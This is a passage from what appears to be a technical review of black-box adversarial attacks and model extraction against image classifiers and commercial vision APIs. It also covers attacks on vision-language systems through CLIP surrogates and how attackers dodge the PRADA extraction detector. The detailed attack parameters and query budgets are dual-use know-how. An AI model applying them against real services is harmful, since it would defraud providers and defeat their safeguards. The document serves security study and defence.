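Their map suggests why. Near the photograph, the region with the correct label ended in about the same place for every network. Farther out, the wrong label that came next varied, even among the three ResNets. An untargeted attack only has to cross the shared border, whereas a targeted attack has to reach a region whose location differs from model to model. No network had more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the map, so moving along one gradient can't reach most targets, however far the attacker goes.

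Ensembles helped a lot here. With four surrogates, the held-out network returned the target label for 11% to 46% of images, although the changes to the images were also larger. On a similar map drawn for an ensemble attack, the four surrogates' target regions lined up well, and the held-out ResNet-101 had a much smaller target region in the same place.

### Surrogates that match pictures to text

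An ImageNet surrogate knows 1,000 labels, and a hidden service may use others. CLIP partly removes this problem. It has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text, and it trains them together on millions of captioned pictures so that matching pairs end up close. An attacker can then aim for any phrase t by choosing the change that maximises

cos(E(x′), T(t)),

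where E and T are the image and text networks and cos is the cosine similarity of their outputs. An untargeted attack lowers the similarity to the true description instead.

Many recent systems that answer questions about pictures contain an image network of this kind. A user can turn such a system into an image classifier by asking it to reply with only the name of a category, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) does on CIFAR-10. The paper describes CLIP ViT-L/14 as a widely used surrogate and tests its attack on open systems and on GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two of the open systems, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use the same ViT-L/14 as their image network. An attacker who uses that surrogate effectively has white-box access to part of these two systems, so success on them is weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a service whose image network is secret.

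Targeted rates on open systems are now far above those of 2016. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports targeted success on 89.4% of attempts against UniDiffuser, 94.7% against BLIP-2 and 96.4% against LLaVA. A version with one term in its loss instead of four reached 48.2%, 70.6% and 27.6%, so much of the gain came from the choice of loss. These systems describe pictures in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, which makes the rates hard to compare with those on ImageNet.

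Attacks can still overfit to the surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) argues that this may be worse in image-text models, because an attack that weakens the match between a picture and its description can depend on how one particular model links the two. Such an attack may still fool the surrogate but become unreliable on models built differently.

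### Letting surrogates choose the direction and queries check it

Juuti and colleagues designed PRISM, an attack for services that return only the top label and its score. It combines a transfer attack, which on its own uses only other models, with a query attack, which on its own uses only the hidden model's answers.

PRISM begins with a photograph that already has the target label, as the NES attack does when scores are limited, and gradually makes it resemble the original photograph. NES uses queries at every stage, whereas PRISM chooses the direction of each change without queries, using about ten surrogates with the logit ensemble and momentum.

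PRISM starts by allowing each pixel value to differ from the original photograph by up to 0.5. At each step, it changes the image in the direction that raises the target label's score on the surrogates, then clips every pixel value to within the current limit. It lowers the limit by 0.005 at a time and sends its first query to the service only after 90 reductions, when the limit reaches 0.05. If the service returns the target label, the attack ends. Otherwise, PRISM keeps adjusting and checking the image, and after repeated failures it can return to an earlier image on which the target's score was at least 20%.

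Juuti and colleagues set up 100 targeted tasks with the ImageNet photographs that Liu and colleagues had used, taking the label of the next photograph in the list as each target. They attacked four networks with ε = 0.05 and never used a network as a surrogate against itself. The surrogates were ten or eleven published networks from the ResNet, DenseNet, VGG and SqueezeNet families. The table shows success rates, with queries per successful attack in brackets.

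| Victim | One transferred image | Transfer, up to 1,000 queries | PRISM, up to 1,000 queries | NES, up to 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 12% | 26% | 69% (median 11) | 88% (average 44,158) |
| ResNet-101 | 47% | 83% | 88% (median 8) | 89% (average 32,864) |
| VGG-16 | 47% | 82% | 89% (median 10) | 94% (average 28,875) |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 84% | 95% (median 8) | 91% (average 34,689) |

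Continuing a transfer attack and checking the label after each further change was enough to raise success above 80% on three networks. PRISM's starting point mattered most on Inception-v3, where it succeeded on 69 tasks instead of 26. A transfer attack starts outside the target region and has to find it within a small limit, whereas PRISM starts inside it. In one example that Juuti and colleagues traced, a photograph of a water buffalo turned into one of a gull without leaving the "water buffalo" region. Part of the buffalo's head remained faintly visible in the pattern of changes.

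Juuti and colleagues say PRISM needs up to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than NES, but they compare PRISM's medians with NES's averages, which a few hard images can inflate. Their combination of transfer, PRISM and a variant gives a fairer comparison, averaging 28 to 107 queries per success with a limit of 1,000. That is still about 400 to 1,200 times fewer than NES. However, the combination solved only 74% of the tasks on Inception-v3, and NES's average includes harder tasks.

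Inception-v3 was the hardest victim to fool throughout. Juuti and colleagues attribute this to resizing, because the attacker sent 224-by-224-pixel images, which the network enlarges to 299 by 299. Another likely reason is that the surrogates included no Inception network. Architecture clearly mattered elsewhere. When Juuti and colleagues built up the ensemble one network at a time, adding VGG-11 raised PRISM's success on VGG-16 from 54% to 85%.

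Using more surrogates also generally helped. Against Inception-v3, PRISM succeeded on 2% of tasks with one surrogate, 26% with five and 69% with ten, and the median number of queries fell from 89 to 11. Adding SqueezeNet helped even though it is a small and relatively inaccurate network.

### The agile attacker

No single method was best on every task. Transfer solved the easy tasks with one query but failed on others, while NES solved most tasks but needed many queries. Juuti and colleagues therefore considered an agile attacker, who starts with methods that need few queries and moves on when they fail. In their version, the attacker sends one transferred image, uses PRISM for queries 2 to 50, and then switches until query 1,000 to a variant that picks a random subset of the surrogates at each step. The attacker uses NES only on the tasks that remain.

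| Victim | Agile attacker | NES alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 94%, average 13,477 queries | 88%, average 44,158 queries |
| ResNet-101 | 100%, average 2,882 | 89%, average 32,864 |
| VGG-16 | 97%, average 3,497 | 94%, average 28,875 |
| ResNet-152 | 100%, average 1,419 | 91%, average 34,689 |

The agile attacker succeeded more often and used between about a third and a twenty-fourth as many queries. A few hard tasks still account for nearly all of its queries. On Inception-v3, the low-query methods solved 74 tasks with an average of 107 queries each, which implies that the 20 left to NES took about 63,000 each. An attacker who can choose among many pictures would drop those 20.

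Juuti and colleagues chose when to switch methods using the same 100 tasks on which they measured the results, so an attacker facing a new model might time the switches less well. But the order of the methods should matter more than the exact timing. Even the simplest version, which sends one transferred image and then starts NES, reduced the average number of queries by between 40% and 60% on the two ResNets and VGG-16. On Inception-v3, where few images transferred, it reduced the average by only 9%.

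### When the training data differs

The surrogate and victim models in these experiments were all trained on ImageNet and used the same 1,000 labels. If shared fragile patterns cause transfer, these conditions are close to the best case for the attacker. A commercial provider may instead train on private pictures and use its own labels.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) gives some idea of how much the training data matters. It describes using four ImageNet networks to make adversarial examples, with a perturbation limit of 10/255 (about 0.04), and testing them on classifiers trained on other datasets. One version of the attack reduced a bird-species classifier's accuracy to 18.5%, but a classifier of house-number digits was still right 89.2% of the time. ImageNet contains many birds but little that resembles a house-number digit.

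Juuti and colleagues tried PRISM on Google Cloud Vision, whose training data and labels differed from those of their surrogates. They used the photograph of skiers from the NES attack and tried to get it labelled "Canidae", the dog family, at the same limit of ε = 0.10. Because the surrogates were less useful here, they checked every intermediate image instead of waiting until the limit had shrunk, which takes at least 40 queries. In May 2019 the attack needed about 500 queries on average, and their published example took 390. Four months earlier, 425 had been enough at the stricter limit of 0.05, so the service may have become harder to fool. An adversarial image published by the NES team in 2017 no longer worked by March 2019.

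They estimate from the NES attack's roughly 170 steps that it took about 20,000 queries on this service. PRISM therefore used about one-fortieth as many. That was still about 50 times its median query count on the ImageNet networks. The increase suggests how much shared training data had helped there, though part of it comes from checking the intermediate images. The demonstration covers one pair of pictures and gives no success rate.

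### Surrogates in a label-only search

Surrogates can also help an attacker who sees no scores. Label-only attacks such as Sign-OPT and RayS use most of their queries on directions that turn out to be worse. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates to suggest directions and the hidden model's labels to choose between them. A misleading surrogate can ruin an attack that relies on transfer alone, but here it only wastes some queries.

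One of its tests used ImageNet classifiers as surrogates to attack a CLIP model, on 1,000 images that all the models recognised. The surrogates had been trained on labelled photographs, and the victim on images with captions from the internet. Attacks still improved as the number of surrogates rose to five.

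## What does copying a model through its API achieve?

A copy trained on a hosted model's answers can replace the original, which can cost the provider revenue, or serve as a surrogate that makes it easier to find inputs that fool the original. A copy that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for the other.

### Solving for the weights

Some models are simple enough to copy exactly. A logistic regression with d inputs computes

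p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β),

where the attacker doesn't know the d weights w or the constant term β. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), undoes σ, so each score that the service returns gives a linear equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β = log(p/(1 − p)).

Tramèr and colleagues needed only d + 1 queries to solve for the d + 1 unknowns, as long as none of the equations followed from the others.

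The three-pixel classifier has three weights and a constant term of zero. The attacker doesn't know in advance that the constant is zero, so copying the model takes four queries.

| Image sent | Score returned | Logit | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | constant term is 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | weight of a is 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | weight of b is −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.622 | 0.5 | weight of c is 0.5 |

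These four queries give the attacker the model's whole formula, so the attacker can compute the best step from any image without another query. Finite differences took six queries to measure the gradient at a single image.

Rounding the scores does little to protect such a simple model. If the service returned only two decimal places, the attacker would get weights of 1.99, −0.99 and 0.49, which lead to the same adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic regressions with several labels. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels.

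They also copied models on two commercial services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, a classifier for small images of handwritten digits had 64 inputs and ten labels, giving 65 unknowns per label, or 650 in total. Copying it took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Copying a model trained on census-style income data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

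BigML's models were decision trees, which put an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint with a fixed label and score. A tree has no smooth formula to solve, but the score often identifies the endpoint. The attacker can change one feature of the input at a time and watch for a new score to find where each question divides the data. This took 1,150 queries for a tree that judged credit risk and 4,013 for one built from a survey about steak. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

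The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on the model's size, not on the amount of data it was trained on. A customer could have a service train a logistic regression on millions of records, then copy it with no more queries than it would take to copy one trained on a hundred.

Copying a two-label logistic regression took about 2,050 queries on average when the service returned only labels, compared with 41 when it returned scores. With only labels, an attacker who accepted just over 99% agreement with the original model needed 827 queries.

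### Why copies of deep networks are approximate

Equation solving is less reliable when a model has a hidden layer, because the equations are no longer linear. An attacker has to search for a solution by gradual adjustment and can end up with one that fits imperfectly. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs with 2,225 queries, and on 99.96% with 11,125.

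Large image classifiers have many millions of weights. At one query per weight and $1.00 per 1,000 images, copying a network with 200 million weights would cost $200,000 before any volume discount. People who copy deep networks therefore train their own network to give similar answers on the kinds of pictures they care about, rather than trying to recover the weights.

A copy's similarity to the service can mean its accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct label, or its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same label as the service. Suppose a service labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. A copy that corrects all ten of its mistakes but makes five new ones is 95% accurate, yet it agrees with the service on only 85 pictures. That copy would suit a reseller very well, but an attacker looking for pictures that fool the service might prefer a less accurate copy that shares the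 service's mistakes.

### A copy made for evasion

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) built copies of models for evasion, using only the labels the service returned. Their attacker starts with a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit, and chooses a type of network suited to images. The service labels the seed pictures, and the attacker trains the network on them.

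The first copy is poor because it has seen so few pictures. To get more, the attacker makes a new picture from each old one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)),

where y is the label that the service gave to x, F_y is the copy's score for that label and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. This is the fast gradient sign step put to a different use. It moves each pixel in the direction that most affects the copy's score, because that is where the attacker most needs to know what the service does. For example, a surrogate of the three-pixel classifier that uses 1.8a − 1.2b − 0.2c would turn (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), labelled "yes", into (0.6, 0.4, 0.4).

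The service labels the new pictures, which doubles the training set, and the attacker retrains the copy. After several rounds, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the copy and sends them to the service. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise instead of the calculated training pictures, the copies failed to learn.

The researchers' main target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and the service trained a model with 94.97% accuracy but did not disclose its design. They then built a copy of the model, starting from 150 digits outside its training data. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with this copy. For a second copy, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the misclassification rate was 78.72%.

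Papernot and colleagues give the number of labelled pictures as 6,400. That is 100 doubled six times, which fits the hand-drawn set. By the same rule, the copy behind the 84.24% figure would have used 9,600.

On similar digit models at Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. With 2,000 queries and a better way of choosing new pictures, the rate on Google's model rose to 97.72%.

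These were easy targets. The images were greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, with ten possible labels, and Papernot and colleagues had created all three models in their own accounts. A change of ε = 0.3, the limit used here, would be obvious in a photograph. The rates also include digits the services would have got wrong anyway, about 5% at MetaMind and 8% at the other two. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, so an attacker who used its scores could have copied it exactly.

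In the same experiments, attacks using a copy defeated defensive distillation, as the Boundary Attack did, probably because a copy doesn't share the flattened gradients that protect the original. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, gave mixed results. When the model was trained with changes of 0.15, an attack with changes of 0.3 (ε = 0.3) fooled it 10.12% of the time using its real weights and 38.54% using a copy. Training with changes of 0.3 reduced the success rate using a copy to 1.31%, so the defence worked once the training changes were as large as the attacker's.

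### Copying photograph classifiers

According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Papernot and colleagues' method of making new pictures worked only on small data sets. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) took a simpler approach to more realistic models, sending ordinary photographs to the target model and training their own network on its outputs.

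The photographs don't have to resemble the victim's training data. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an attacker who takes them from ImageNet without knowing the victim's architecture or even what its labels mean. A photograph of a bus sent to a classifier of bird species has no correct label, but the full list of scores shows how closely the classifier matches it to each species. Thousands of these lists reveal a lot about how the classifier works. *Knockoff Nets* reports that the method works even if the copy has a different architecture from the victim's.

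Orekondy and colleagues also made what they called a reasonable copy of a popular image analysis API for as little as $30. At Google's and Amazon's current first-tier prices, $30 buys 20,000 to 30,000 queries. Later methods generate artificial pictures, so the attacker needs no photographs, but they take millions of queries. Knockoff Nets remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two extraction attacks.

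The attack works partly because the attacker starts with a published, pre-trained network that already recognises edges, textures and objects, so it only has to learn a new set of labels from the victim's outputs. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes a re-test in which Knockoff Nets performed well, provided that both the victim and the copy used pre-trained networks. A model trained from scratch might therefore be harder to copy.

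In *CloudLeak* (2020), Yu, Yang and colleagues reduced the number of queries further. They also started from pre-trained networks and retrained only the last few layers. They computed adversarial examples on the copy and sent the API the ones the copy was least certain about, rather than random pictures. Such pictures lie near the decision boundary, where the attacker learns most from each answer. Their own method for making them, FeatureFool, changes a picture until the network's internal description of it resembles that of a picture from another category.

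The table shows results at the largest query budget for each service. Yu and colleagues trained the two Microsoft models themselves, while the Clarifai and Face++ models belonged to the vendors.

| Victim | Queries | Query fees | Victim's accuracy | Copy, random pictures | Copy, FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.9% | 70.0% | 76.1% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.7% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
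| Clarifai, unsafe images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.1% | 76.1% | 91.6% |
| Face++, facial emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.1% | 58.1% | 70.8% |

They got similar results for models they had trained on IBM's and Google's services. The copy of the Google model classified flowers with 88.1% accuracy after 2,550 queries, compared with 89.2% for the original.

Remarkably, a few dollars in fees bought copies whose accuracy was within about three percentage points of the originals'. But the tasks were narrow, with between two and 102 labels, whereas a general labelling service may have thousands. The test sets were also small. Clarifai's had 1,000 pictures, so a gap of half a percentage point means five pictures.

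It is also unclear how much of the copies' ability came from the services. A pre-trained network might have learned to separate unsafe pictures from safe ones nearly as well from 1,500 hand-labelled pictures. If so, the API usefully saved the attacker some tedious labelling, but the copy is weak evidence about what was special in Clarifai's model.

### When does a copy pay for itself?

Copying saves money if the query fees plus the cost of training the copy are less than the fees it avoids. The owner of the copy also has to pay to run it. Write Q for the number of queries used in copying, p for the price of a query, T for the cost of training, N for the number of images to label afterwards and s for the cost of running the copy on one image. The condition is

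Qp + T < N(p − s).

For a logistic regression, T is close to zero because a laptop can solve the equations in seconds. Anyone who wants many more than d + 1 predictions has a reason to copy the model.

For a photograph classifier, T is likely to be much larger than the fees. The CloudLeak prices exclude computing, pictures and labour. Suppose these come to $5,000, the attacker sends 20,000 queries at $1.50 per 1,000, and running the copy costs $0.50 per 1,000 images. The copy then costs $5,030 to make and saves $1 per 1,000 images, so it pays for itself after about five million images. The business described earlier with 50 million images a month, which could save $27,500 a month at Google's list prices, would recover its costs within a week, while the one with 20,000 images a month would need more than 20 years.

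The calculation assumes that the copy is as good as the original. The Microsoft flower copy was 2.55 percentage points less accurate than the original. On 50 million images a month, that gap would mean about 1.3 million extra mistakes. If each mistake cost three cents to correct, the business would lose about $38,000 a month, more than it saved by using the copy. It would also have to pay to copy the model again to benefit from any improvements the provider made.

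### Good enough to fool, too poor to sell

Customers would not pay much for Papernot and colleagues' copies. The copy that began with hand-drawn digits was only 67.00% accurate, compared with nearly 95% for the original, but its adversarial examples fooled the original 78.72% of the time. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a copy with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from copies with 71.42%. *D-ADD* (2025) likewise notes that copies made for evasion are much less accurate than those made by other extraction methods.

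The three-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker's copy uses a − b + c instead of 2a − b + 0.5c. The copy labels (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) "no", while the original labels it "yes", so the copy would make a bad replacement. But its weights have the same signs as the original's, so from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both sets of weights lead to the same adversarial example.

The copied model's mistakes also matter less to an attacker planning evasion than to a reseller. The attacker can test each finished image on the service and discard the failures, while the reseller's customers rely on every label and usually can't tell which ones are wrong.

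When Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied digit and traffic-sign classifiers in *PRADA*, training on the original model's scores instead of its labels made adversarial examples transfer better in every setup, but hardly changed how often the copy's predictions matched the original's on ordinary pictures. If that holds for larger models, withholding scores makes copies less useful for evasion but does little to stop a reseller.

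Juuti and colleagues also disagree with Papernot and colleagues, who concluded that the choice of network architecture had a limited effect on transfer, although their own transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%. Juuti and colleagues tried 20 mismatched pairs of architectures, and 19 transferred less well than matched pairs. A more complex copy was usually at least as accurate.

An attacker may not need a copy. DPAttack, which uses only labels, averaged 180 queries per photograph in its ImageNet test. At that rate, spending 6,400 queries on a copy would save queries only if the attacker had more than about 36 pictures to disguise. The number is rough because the tasks differ, but copying suits a spammer with thousands of pictures better than a seller with one.

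### Detecting copying as it happens

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed, records the distance between each new picture a customer submits and that customer's nearest earlier picture with the same predicted label. For ordinary customers, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes every new picture by changing an old one by a fixed amount produces many nearly identical distances, which show up as a spike.

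After 100 queries, PRADA starts computing the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the distances depart from a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic drops below a threshold δ. On the digit model, with δ = 0.96, it detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, 20 after the attacker had finished with the seed set, and raised no false alarms.

PRADA had more trouble with traffic signs. A threshold that avoided false alarms missed one of the four attacks, whose large steps resembled the distances between real pictures. Raising the threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but PRADA then also flagged a simulated car that was using the service legitimately, because the car photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached and its pictures were as closely related as an attacker's.

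Attackers can also hide the spike by adding queries that fill in the rest of the curve. In simulations, this took three to ten extra queries for every query in the attack. For one attack on the digit model, hiding 1,600 useful queries took 14,274 extra ones, which would add only about $14 to the bill at $1.00 per 1,000. Making suitable pictures is harder than paying for the queries, and several simple approaches based on random noise failed.

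Yu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival defence, re-tested PRADA with their own attacks. On the traffic-sign model, a threshold of 0.92 missed most of the attacks, while 0.97 caught all of them after 110 queries. But on the flower model, a higher threshold led to false alarm rates of up to 93%, which no provider could accept.

Knockoff Nets poses a more basic problem for PRADA because it can use unaltered photographs. The distances between these photographs need not look artificial, so PRADA may have nothing to detect. PRADA also examines one customer at a time, but Papernot and colleagues pointed out that several people could share the queries.

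### Proving it afterwards

Watermarking is meant to help an owner recognise a copy of their model. The owner trains the model to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures. If a competitor's model gives the same wrong labels, it was probably copied from the owner's.

Suppose there are 20 secret pictures and ten possible labels. An unrelated model that had a one-in-ten chance of matching each secret label would match at least half of them only about seven times in a million. The evidence can therefore be strong even if the copy has lost part of the watermark.

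However, a copy made through an API may never acquire the watermark. Someone who steals the weights also takes the odd answers, but someone who trains a copy on queries learns only from the pictures they send, which are unlikely to include the secret ones. The provider can instead give wrong answers to a small share of ordinary queries and record them, hoping that a copy trained on those answers will repeat them. Honest customers would then get some wrong labels too. If one answer in 1,000 were deliberately wrong, a provider that sold a billion queries would have given a million wrong answers.

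Further training may also weaken a watermark, and the owner can check for one only by querying the suspected copy. The owner can do this if a rival sells access to the copy, but not if a company uses it only to label its own photographs or an attacker keeps it to compute adversarial examples.

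## How well do these attacks work on commercial services?

Researchers who test an attack on a commercial service first have to decide what counts as a mistake, because the service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. In a laboratory test, the network picks one label from a fixed list that also contains the correct label, so the two can be compared directly. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Amazon's Rekognition labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. All three labels are reasonable, but a test that checked only the top label for "baseball" would record an error. For a handwritten zero, Rekognition returned "text", "number" and "symbol", but did not name the digit.

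### What counts as fooling a service

Mao and colleagues matched the two vocabularies with a class mapping. For each ImageNet category, they looked at every label that a service gave to unaltered photographs and picked out by hand the ones they would accept as correct. For a baseball, they accepted "sports" as well as "baseball". They also set a confidence threshold for each service and ignored any label that scored below it. Write P for the list of labels l and scores s in one response, M for the set of accepted labels and σ for the threshold. The response counts as correct if

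l ∈ M and s > σ for at least one pair (l, s) in P.

An attack succeeds only if no accepted label passes the threshold. A looser rule requires only that the top label change. In the table, the first column of scores is Rekognition's real response to the baseball image, and the other two are invented responses to altered versions of the image.

| Label | Original | Altered picture A | Altered picture B |
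|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 91.7% | 84% | 48% |
| Sphere | 86.7% | 88% | 88% |
| Baseball | 78.9% | 71% | 45% |

Picture A succeeds under the looser rule because the top label has changed from "sports" to "sphere". It fails under the stricter rule because "sports" and "baseball" both still meet the 50% threshold. Picture B succeeds under both rules, even though the response still includes both accepted labels.

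The better rule depends on how the customer uses the labels. A marketplace that rejects every picture scoring above 50% for "weapon" will still reject a picture if that label drops from first place to third, as long as its score stays above 50%. An archive that files each photograph under its top label would misfile picture A.

The researcher's choices also affect the measured success rate. If the mapping leaves out an acceptable label, some correct responses count as mistakes, and if it is too broad, some real mistakes are missed. Mao and colleagues set the threshold at 50% for Google and Amazon and at 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, which gave many of their labels low scores. Because of these choices, they advise against ranking the services by the results.

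### A transfer study with 36,000 pictures

Earlier demonstrations on commercial services often used only one or two pictures. Mao and colleagues took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet categories and altered each one in 180 ways by combining nine attack methods with 20 surrogates. They sent the resulting 36,000 pictures to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud. These were pure transfer attacks, made without using feedback from the services.

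The perturbation limit was ε = 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that people can see faint noise at this limit and call the experiment a stress test.

The table gives average rates for the ResNet surrogates, which account for 162 of the 180 settings. An attacker who chose one of these settings at random could expect these rates.

| Service | No accepted label for the correct category | Surrogate's wrong category present |
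|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The last column shows how often the service made the same mistake as the surrogate. Mao and colleagues contrast these rates with the 2016 ImageNet tests, in which a chosen label almost never transferred. However, the wrong category was whichever of only ten categories the surrogate returned, and in most cases the attacker had not chosen it in advance. Some matches may also be coincidences, since a service can list labels for two categories even without an attack. The column is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can make a service return a particular label.

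Mao and colleagues also tested gender classification, which avoids the vocabulary problem because there is only one wrong answer. They used 200 photographs of faces to test Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, but not Google, which did not offer this feature. On average, Amazon labelled 2.8% of the altered pictures of women as male and 3.6% of the altered pictures of men as female. The corresponding rates were 6.9% and 11.7% for Baidu, and 8.2% and 4.9% for Alibaba. A service can therefore be more robust to one mistake than to the opposite one.

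### How many of the mistakes did the attacks cause?

The averages include pictures that the services would have got wrong even if unaltered. If a service mislabels 10% of the original photographs and 15% of the altered ones, the attack has added only about five percentage points. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered pictures when they chose their thresholds, but did not subtract those errors from the attack rates.

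The weakest attacks show roughly how vulnerable these services are. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, so its nearly unchanged images should rarely fool another model. Mao and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates how much each attack method adds to a service's error rate. Combining its coefficients gives the approximate rates below for DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

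| Service | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 18% | 30% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 14% | 26% | 36.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 2% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1% | 14% | 25.4% |

If DeepFool's tiny changes had almost no effect, more than three-quarters of the errors in Google's 23.2% average would have occurred without an attack, compared with less than a third of those in Amazon's 7.1%. This estimate is rough because the regression assumes that each method adds the same number of percentage points on every service. It also fits poorly with Mao and colleagues' remark that the services had similar accuracy on unaltered pictures. If their accuracy was nearly equal on these 200 photographs, even DeepFool fooled Google much more often than Amazon. Sending the 200 originals to each service and reporting the errors beside the attack rates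 would show how many errors occur without an attack.

The choice of attack matters, though. The fast gradient sign method's error rate was about 12 percentage points higher than DeepFool's, and errors on unaltered photographs can't explain the difference because both methods started from the same photographs. An attacker could do better by choosing the surrogate well. With a pre-trained VGG-16 as the surrogate, a second regression implies that the fast gradient sign method would produce error rates of about 45% on Google, 42% on Baidu, 30% on Alibaba and 29% on Amazon. These rates also include errors the services would have made on the unaltered photographs.

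Random noise worked surprisingly well. Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns on the surrogate until one fooled it. They used no gradients, yet the resulting pictures fooled the services more often than pictures made with the fast gradient sign method did on average.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. But the noise was visible, so it may have made the photographs harder to recognise. Trying patterns on the surrogate may also have favoured photographs that were already close to a decision boundary. In a separate comparison, Mao and colleagues found that photographs the surrogate already misclassified made better starting points for an attack.

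The total size of the change to an image, measured by L2 distance, had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the misclassification rate, while the largest change to any one pixel value had a correlation of at most 0.41. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore have very different chances of fooling a commercial service, because one may change every pixel by the full amount and the other only a few pixels.

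### Which laboratory findings held up?

Mao and colleagues confirmed that attacks that take one large step transfer better than those that take many small steps. The fast gradient sign method raised the misclassification rate by about seven percentage points more than PGD, which repeats the same step. As in the momentum experiments, an attack that fits the surrogate too closely transfers poorly.

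Unlike Demontis and colleagues, who studied smaller models, they did not find that simpler surrogates work better. Among the ResNets, depth made no clear difference to attacks on object labels. Among the VGG networks, the 16-layer version did about eight percentage points better than the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions. No family of surrogates was consistently best, although an earlier laboratory study had found that VGG networks transferred best.

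A more accurate surrogate did not always help either. Pre-training on the whole of ImageNet made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, but the services' misclassification rate fell by 1.8 percentage points, while the rate at which they repeated the surrogate's mistake rose by two points. An attacker therefore can't tell from a surrogate's accuracy alone how closely it resembles the hidden model.

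In laboratory work, researchers had also raised κ, the gap between the surrogate's logits for the wrong label and for the runner-up, to push an adversarial example deeper into the wrong region. But doubling all the logits doubles κ without changing any label. With only two labels, a gap of 10 already gives the wrong label a probability above 0.9999, so a gap of 20 barely changes it. In the commercial tests, the gap between the two labels' probabilities predicted success, while κ did not. Raising κ from 60 to 200 on one surrogate did not improve the attack against Amazon and left the attacker with about a quarter fewer usable pictures.

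None of the nine methods used momentum or combined several surrogates, both of which had greatly improved transfer in the laboratory, so the study provides little evidence about the best transfer attacks available in 2022. Newer methods continue to perform better, both against commercial services and in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that their attack, which seeks flat regions of the surrogate's loss, beat rival transfer methods on Baidu's service.

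### About twenty queries per picture

An attacker who can see the service's answers may do much better. In *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DPAttack, the label-only method described earlier, on four commercial services. They chose photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set and compared DPAttack with ADBA, the strongest competing method in their laboratory tests. The table shows results for untargeted attacks in which DPAttack set its block size automatically. The averages cover successful attacks only.

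| Service | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | Mean queries | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | Mean queries | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 100% | 19 | 53% | 28 | 100% |
| Imagga | 100% | 20 | 83% | 105 | 100% |
| Baidu | 90% | 20 | 65% | 26 | 99% |
| Tencent | 75% | 20 | 33% | 26 | 97% |

Choosing the block size uses about 15 of those queries, which leaves very few for improving the image. In most cases, the starting pattern must have been almost enough on its own. In the laboratory, DPAttack had succeeded on only 39.5% of photographs within 20 queries against ResNet-50.

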